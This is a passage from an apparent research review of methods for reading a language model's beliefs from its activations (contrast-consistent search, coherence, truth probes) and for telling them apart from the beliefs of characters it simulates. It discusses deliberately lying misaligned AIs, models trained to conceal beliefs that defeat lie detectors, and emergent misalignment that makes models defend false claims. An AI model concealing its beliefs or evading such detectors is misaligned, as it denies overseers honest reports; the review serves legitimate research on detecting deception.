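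Harder statements seem to need their own truth directions. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so missing information cannot explain the first probe's failure. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made its truth direction nearly orthogonal to the original.

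A reporter that switches directions depending on the task and prompt takes longer to specify than one that always uses the same direction. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and read only the last token, so a simpler encoding may exist at other tokens or in larger models.

Two findings suggest that truth becomes simpler to read as models learn more. Bao and colleagues found that truth directions carry over to negated statements more reliably in more capable models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single truth axis with a full linear probe in small language models, and reports that the more facts a model cannot produce, the further the axis falls behind the probe. A stronger model should therefore encode the same facts more simply, though the gap between axis and probe could reappear on questions at the edge of its knowledge.

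Using a larger model does not clearly make it easier to separate truth from a character's view. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reversals were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion. None of these studies tests a model close to the current frontier.

### Short descriptions

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a labelling. An arbitrary labelling of 1,000 yes-or-no questions takes about 1,000 bits, one for each answer. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings can have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so requiring a short description rules out almost all the labellings that the theorem allows.

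Preferring the simplest feature does not rule out "true if the text ends in Banana", because that feature is also simple. Picking one word from a list of 32,768 takes 15 bits, and stating the rule takes a few more.

Whether a character's view takes longer to describe than the truth depends on the language of the description. One example is the Alice who is right about everything except companies. In a language with words for "true" and "about a company", her view is "true, but reversed if about a company", which is longer than "true". If the language has a word for "what Alice thinks" instead of "true", her view is shorter, because truth becomes "what Alice thinks, but reversed if about a company". A model trained mostly on Alice's writing might well represent claims in the second language.

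Counting the bits in a probe is not enough either. At 8 bits per weight, a direction in 4,096 dimensions takes 32,768 bits, far more than listing the 1,000 answers. Every direction also takes the same number of bits in this encoding, so the count cannot distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for "Banana".

### Coherence as description length

Qiu and colleagues use the pretrained model as the description language. A standard coding method can encode a set of answers using the joint probability behind their coherence measure, so a set with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. The most coherent answers therefore have the shortest description under the model.

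Their main theorem concerns a setting with some trusted labels. For a labelling that takes L bits, and N labelled questions, the method maximises

(share of the N labels matched) − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 400 of them with trusted labels, and δ is 0.01. The model predicts each correct answer with a probability of 0.95 and each of Alice's with 0.96, because her opinions follow a stereotype. It starts out thinking a truthful speaker four times as likely as an Alice. It also notices the "Banana" rule after 20 examples and then follows it with a probability of 0.99:

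| Labelling | Length in bits | Labels matched | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Alice's answers | 61 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "Banana" rule | 34 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Coin toss | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.58 | −1.08 |

The correct answers rank first when the labels are used, but without labels only length matters, and the "Banana" rule ranks first, followed by Alice's answers. Alice's answers rank above the correct ones because they are slightly more predictable, which saves about 0.015 bits per question. After about 130 questions, this saving outweighs the model's initial preference for a truthful speaker. Even with the labels, Alice's answers would rank above the correct ones if she were wrong on only 3% of the labelled questions instead of 10%.

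The theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the winning labelling. The bound is highest when the prior, here the pretrained model, is closest to the distribution that the correct answers come from. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are, as the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one with a code designed for the other. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available because it has learned from the most data.

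They acknowledge that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, that the bound concerns unusually bad outcomes, and that they have not compared coherence with other regularisers. A more basic difficulty for finding knowledge is that pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of human text, which is close to the distribution of correct answers only where people are mostly right.

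Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the idea extends to searches without a separate term for labels. The prior already reflects the data it learned from, so they propose that maximising coherence alone is asymptotically equivalent to the full method if the number of unlabelled questions is chosen suitably. They support this with a heuristic argument and leave the proof to future work. They also warn that too many unlabelled questions could overwhelm what the model learned from its training data.

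### When the prior favours a common error

Qiu and colleagues address the worry that coherence would lead to conspiracy theories. They argue that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data and so score badly. Their argument is good for fringe beliefs, but not for misconceptions that most writers share.

They also state a condition for the method to work. The true labelling must have a shorter description than the average labelling drawn from the prior. In the earlier example with four claims about whales, bats and salmon, whether this holds depends on the starting odds between a biologist and an Alice:

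| Starting odds | Bits for the truth | Bits for Alice's view | Average for a labelling drawn from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for a biologist | 0.62 | 2.62 | 1.83 |
| 4 to 1 for an Alice | 2.62 | 0.62 | 1.83 |

In the second row the condition fails, and the search would select the claim that whales are fish. Qiu and colleagues accept that the result in such cases can be coherent but false. They suggest that models with better reasoning would detect contradictions that are not obvious from the training text, which could help if the misconception conflicts with something else the model has learned.

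One of their experiments supports this hope. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related maths problems, and others that were meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. When they instead measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. But GPT-5 produced these errors on request, whereas a shared misconception may come with a set of supporting beliefs that fit together.

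Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows coherence selecting a persona. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, and repeatedly resampled each answer given the others. Although the scientific answers outnumbered the emotional ones three to one, they drifted towards the emotional style over 2,048 rounds, until the model described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers chose the setup in which this effect was clearest, and they measured style, not accuracy.

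## Telling the model's own beliefs from those of a character it simulates

The beliefs of a familiar or well-informed character can pass tests of consistency, predictability and simplicity. Burns expected this problem when CCS appeared, and proposed listing every truth-like feature in a model, then choosing the model's own belief from the list. In an online post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replied that the list could be extremely long and could contain near-copies of the right entry. Several later studies have measured how models represent characters' beliefs, though most train their probes with labels.

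### Burns's four hypotheses

Burns's argument concerns GPT-n, a hypothetical language model that knows the answers to questions no human can answer. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had only a feature for roughly what a human would say is true, and that GPT-n might also have one for what the model itself thinks. The plan for finding that feature rests on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features. On most questions, it is useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think so, but not whether Bill Gates in particular would.
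2. Researchers can find all of these features with something like CCS. After finding one, they can search for another that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
3. One of the features is what the model believes.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature without labels.

Each bit of information can halve the number of candidates. Burns imagined that one to three bits would remain, or two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different. Burns offered the plan as a rough sketch and expected some of the hypotheses to be wrong in some way.

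The number of bits needed matters less than whether anyone can obtain them. Ten questions with known answers could narrow 1,024 candidates to one, if each question ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But if two candidates differ only on questions that nobody can answer, no amount of labelled data will separate them.

### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried to list the candidates in two models from the original study, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. Roger trained a CCS probe, then another with a direction at right angles to the first, and continued this for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly, and less on UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

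Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidate directions for the model's beliefs. Sums of these directions often worked well too. If each direction is either in or out of the sum, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so choosing one takes 20 bits instead of one to three.

Burns replied that the 20 directions might be a single feature if they all sort statements into the same two groups. Suppose a model stores a statement's truth value as +1 or −1 in 20 coordinates, each with a little noise. Each coordinate then gives an accurate probe. The 20 probes are at right angles to one another, but they and their sums all give nearly the same answers.

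Another of Roger's results seems to support this reply, but it doesn't settle how many features there are. Removing a single direction, the one from the average false text to the average true text, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one feature. However, a commenter built an artificial dataset in which two separate dimensions each predicted the label, and removing the same kind of direction also left no good linear classifier.

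High accuracy also limits how much the probes can disagree. Two probes that are each right on 92% of questions can give different answers on at most 16% of them. The sets of beliefs we most need to tell apart would agree on easy benchmarks like these and differ elsewhere. Roger's experiment shows that CCS does not find a unique direction, but not how many distinct sets of opinions the model represents. To count those, a researcher would have to compare the probes' answers to individual questions, including some on which likely characters disagree.

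On new questions, some of the probes gave scores that didn't behave much like truth values. A probe that gives every text a score of 0.4 has a CCS loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, and trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test data. They often scored both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Random, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation uses the more accurate of a probe's two readings. Accuracy on such data is therefore a weak reason to count a direction as a candidate belief.

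### Burns's two selection tests

Suppose the list contains only two features, one representing what a human would say and the other what GPT-n believes. Burns proposed comparing the features' confidence on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The human feature should give about 0.5, meaning "I don't know", while the GPT-n feature should give a value close to 0 or 1.

This test would exclude a cautious human but not an overconfident one, such as an astrologer with firm answers to many questions that careful people leave open. The test is also hard to apply to CCS probes. The CCS loss rewards confidence, so a probe for human opinion might look just as confident as one for the model's belief.

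Burns's other test is for a feature that tracks what a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its users' aims, would say. Suppose researchers have found both this feature and the model's belief, but don't know which is which. The misaligned AI lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns suggested that it would have to lie deliberately, and so would have to represent when it was lying. Its representations should then predict the disagreements better than the honest speaker's do.

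The test works only if the lie is deliberate, because a character who sincerely believes something false has no reason to keep track of where the truth differs. Both speakers also exist within one model, so researchers would first have to work out which activations belong to each. If the honest speaker suspected the liar and kept track of the lies, the comparison could label the honest speaker as the liar and the liar as honest.

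### Simulated agents that are not human

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there will be only a few candidates. They expect the models behind superintelligent agents to simulate many other agents, including superintelligent ones, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. A network can hold more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition), so the number of simulated agents could be extremely large. The model's own knowledge may also be a feature that appears only with particular prompts, so even a complete list of the features found with one prompt could omit it.

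The simulated agents need not be human, which weakens the confidence test. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about the point a researcher is asking about, because considering what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason.

Suppose such an agent agrees with the model on 9,999 questions and differs only on whether a certain plan is safe. It is as knowledgeable and confident as the model, so it passes the confidence test. It is not lying, so the test for liars doesn't apply. A consistency check could exclude it only if its view of the plan conflicted with its other answers. Failing to exclude it would be a problem even for someone who wanted accurate predictions and did not care what the model believed, because the plan's safety may be something nobody can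 check.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they lack solid empirical evidence for these arguments about future models. They tried to show CCS finding other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. Their idea may have been wrong, Chinchilla-70B may have been too weak to detect the pattern, or their code may have had a bug. The probes also did not generalize from the training statements to the ones they used to interpret the results. They became less confident in their original hypothesis, but most of them still gave it a probability of 90–95%, and one gave it 75%. The remaining evidence comes from the Alice experiments, which may have a simpler explanation.

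Five of the authors also gave probabilities for the usefulness of these methods. They were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for putting alignment strategies into practice, and about 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They listed three findings that would substantially change their minds:

- a demonstration, from the model's internal mechanisms, that an agent encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge;
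- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has found.

They think it is moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge in a distinctive way. They spent some time looking for a constraint that would exploit this, but didn't find one.

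### Why coherence cannot identify a believer

The reply also contains a more general argument, which does not depend on how many agents a model simulates. Some constraints, including negation consistency, paraphrase invariance and the rules for compound statements, depend only on the scores a feature gives to a set of statements and on how those statements are related. Truth satisfies these constraints because the statements that are true in any one possible world are consistent with each other. A character's coherent false beliefs describe a different possible world, so they satisfy the constraints too. The constraints therefore can't be used to tell which world is the actual one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this point by listing "true at world w" among the properties that pass tests of coherence.

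The argument applies only to characters who are as coherent as the constraint demands, and only if the probe can read their beliefs from the activations. It does not apply directly to salience, mutual predictability or simplicity, because these also depend on the model. However, they measure how prominent, familiar or accessible a point of view is, and a character's point of view can score well on all three. Labels refer to the world, so they can exclude characters who are wrong about the labelled questions, but not those who are wrong only about unlabelled ones.

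Without labels, a constraint can therefore exclude a coherent character only by referring to the role a feature plays in the model. It also needs a definition of the model's own belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as the stance the default assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they check consistency by sampling five answers to each question. This definition is practical, but the assistant is itself a character the model learned to play. Farquhar and colleagues remark that if a language model contains only simulated characters, it is even less likely to store its own knowledge in a special way. In that case, a researcher can still look for the assistant's beliefs, but choosing the assistant over other characters is a convention.

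### Whether the model uses the feature

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across logical combinations and rewordings of statements, and uniform, so that the same method can read it in different subject areas. The model should also use it to decide what to output, a condition that, unlike coherence, depends on what the representation does in the model.

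One proposed way to test whether a model uses a feature as a belief is to change the model's activations. For example, a researcher could ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the feature as a belief. The test is harder to interpret when nobody knows the model's aims, because an honest model and a deceptive one can use the same belief to produce opposite answers.

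In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2-13B uses a truth direction when it draws inferences. They moved the activations of a premise towards "false" along the direction, and measured where a later, related statement fell along it. Scores for statements that the premise supported dropped by at most about ten percentage points, and scores for statements that it contradicted rose. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show whose beliefs the direction tracks. Schouten and colleagues avoided texts about specific people, but acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

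A character's beliefs can pass the same kind of test. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) with short stories in which a statement could be true from an all-knowing point of view but false according to the main character, or the reverse. Linear probes could read both points of view accurately. Shifting the activations along the resulting directions also improved the model's performance on tasks about what people believe. This is to be expected because a model has to use a character's beliefs to predict what the character will say or do.

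Use alone may even favour the wrong feature. Suppose a model has three features for whether whales are fish: its own belief, Alice's belief, and the belief of whoever is speaking. It copies one of the first two into the last, depending on whether the default assistant or Alice is answering. Reversing each feature would then have these effects:

| Feature reversed | Changes the assistant's answer | Changes Alice's answer | Normal score depends on the speaker |
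|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own belief | Yes | No | No |
| Alice's belief | No | Yes | No |
| Current speaker's belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The current speaker's belief affects the most answers, so a search for the most heavily used feature would select it. Requiring the feature to give the same score whoever is speaking would exclude the current speaker's belief, but not Alice's belief or the model's own. Combining the two criteria works only if the researcher also specifies that the feature must affect the assistant's answers.

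Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of even a single direction can depend on context. They steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a direction to its activations just before it answered questions about chakras. In an empty context, this made the model more inclined to answer "yes", but after the long conversation about chakras, it made the model more inclined to answer "no". The effect was more consistent in a conversation about consciousness. Testing how a model uses a direction in one context therefore doesn't establish what the direction does in another.

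### Whether the feature stays the same across contexts

A belief should not be completely stable, because new evidence ought to change it. The requirement has to be that a feature responds to relevant evidence and not to irrelevant text or a change of speaker. Schouten and colleagues measured the first part of this by putting different premises before a statement. The table shows average scores for a probe trained with labels on Llama-2-7B, using school science questions. The last two rows compare the size of the change caused by an irrelevant premise with the change caused by the real one:

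| Measure | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no premise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score after a supporting premise | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Score after a contradicting premise | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Relative effect of random characters | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Relative effect of an unrelated premise | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Evidence moved the probe's score the right way, even when the training data contained no premises. But without premises in training, a string of random characters moved the score about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error, and Llama-2-13B was not consistently better. A strict stability test would have rejected these directions, although they predicted the right answers well. Stability could still help rank candidate directions, especially if newer models do better.

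Changing the model's role can have a larger effect. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% after the conversation that reversed their truth probe's scores on those questions, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. Adding a final exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers moved the probe's scores partway back. They interpret this as role-playing, not a change in the model's knowledge. If they are right, the probe was measuring something like the current speaker's belief.

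CCS was even less stable than the supervised probe. Lampinen and colleagues trained 100 CCS probes and kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on general facts when there was no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general facts, where the supervised probe had remained fairly reliable. Negation consistency had evidently not led CCS to a feature whose meaning stayed the same over the conversation.

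### Do models store characters' beliefs separately?

The clearest evidence that models separate truth from what a character would accept comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters. For each one, it used statements that are false today, some that the character would have accepted and some that they would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but rejected other falsehoods on similar topics. The direction separating accepted from rejected falsehoods was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

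This only partly provides the first finding that Farquhar and colleagues asked for. The beliefs of two different characters could also lie along separate directions, so finding separate directions doesn't show that either represents the model's own beliefs. The accepted-versus-rejected direction also doesn't fully represent Darwin's beliefs, because the comparison used only false statements and Darwin believed many true ones.

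The same study compared the truth probe with the model's behaviour. It put claims that the characters would have accepted into the model's mouth, then challenged the model to see whether it would defend them. The changes in probe score below are on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour, here harmful medical advice, causes much broader misbehaviour:

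| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in truth score | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 (claims excusing historical evils) | 56% (all topics) |

Among the models trained to answer in character, a claim's probe score also predicted whether the model would defend it. The models defended claims about 7% of the time when the score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. This links the truth feature to behaviour, though only by correlation. It also suggests that if training makes a model defend a character's beliefs and represent them as closer to true, those beliefs may be becoming the model's own.

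von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes follow the default assistant's belief when a character disagrees. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a follower of Ptolemy's astronomy and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the easier test, the assistant's true answer followed an ordinary prompt and the character's false answer followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's prompt.

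They also built tests to find out what else the probes might be tracking. In one, the prompt states that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In another, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. These are the AUROCs of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training | Different prompts | Same prompt | Private belief | Obedience |
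|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple facts only | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |

The last three probes, which come from earlier work, all ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient right ones. The top probe is new. Its training included questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly but the labels still followed the facts, so obedience no longer predicted the label. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models in both tests with characters.

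This is the best evidence so far that a linear direction can keep tracking the assistant's belief while the model plays another character, but it does not show that the direction is specific to the assistant. von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the assistant was wrong, so in their data the assistant's belief is always the correct answer, and a direction that tracks what any well-informed person believes would score just as well. They also needed labels to find the direction, and they tested only single questions, not long conversations like those that reversed the probes on Gemma.

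The results from von Klinski and colleagues give another reason for caution. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all the tests for irrelevant influences, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something they had not identified was still distorting its scores.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, studied 13 models trained to hide beliefs that were visible in their written reasoning. These beliefs also carried over to new tasks, which makes them better candidates for the model's own beliefs than those of a character set up in a prompt. When models were prompted to lie, four lie detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse.

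Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Test models like these let researchers check whether a method finds a hidden belief. The other methods' poor results suggest a method can work on prompted characters but fail on a model that has learned to conceal what it believes.

### One model or many instances

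Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about a case to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers.

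For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Asking for one probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is a behavioural version of the requirement that a model use its beliefs, and capable models meet it well. A model playing a consistent character could also meet it, because the method detects coherent beliefs but can't tell whether they belong to the model or the character.

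Smolin and Wilder then asked whether such a belief belongs to the model or to one instance of it, meaning the model together with the text it has processed so far. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Different instances still tended to have similar beliefs, so an observer could often predict one instance's beliefs from another's, but less accurately.

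On uncertain questions, a model may have no single belief that stays the same across contexts, even if the character it simulates doesn't change. Requiring stability would be more reasonable for settled facts that the model learned in training, but researchers already have labels for most of those. They most need a method that works without labels for the unsettled questions.
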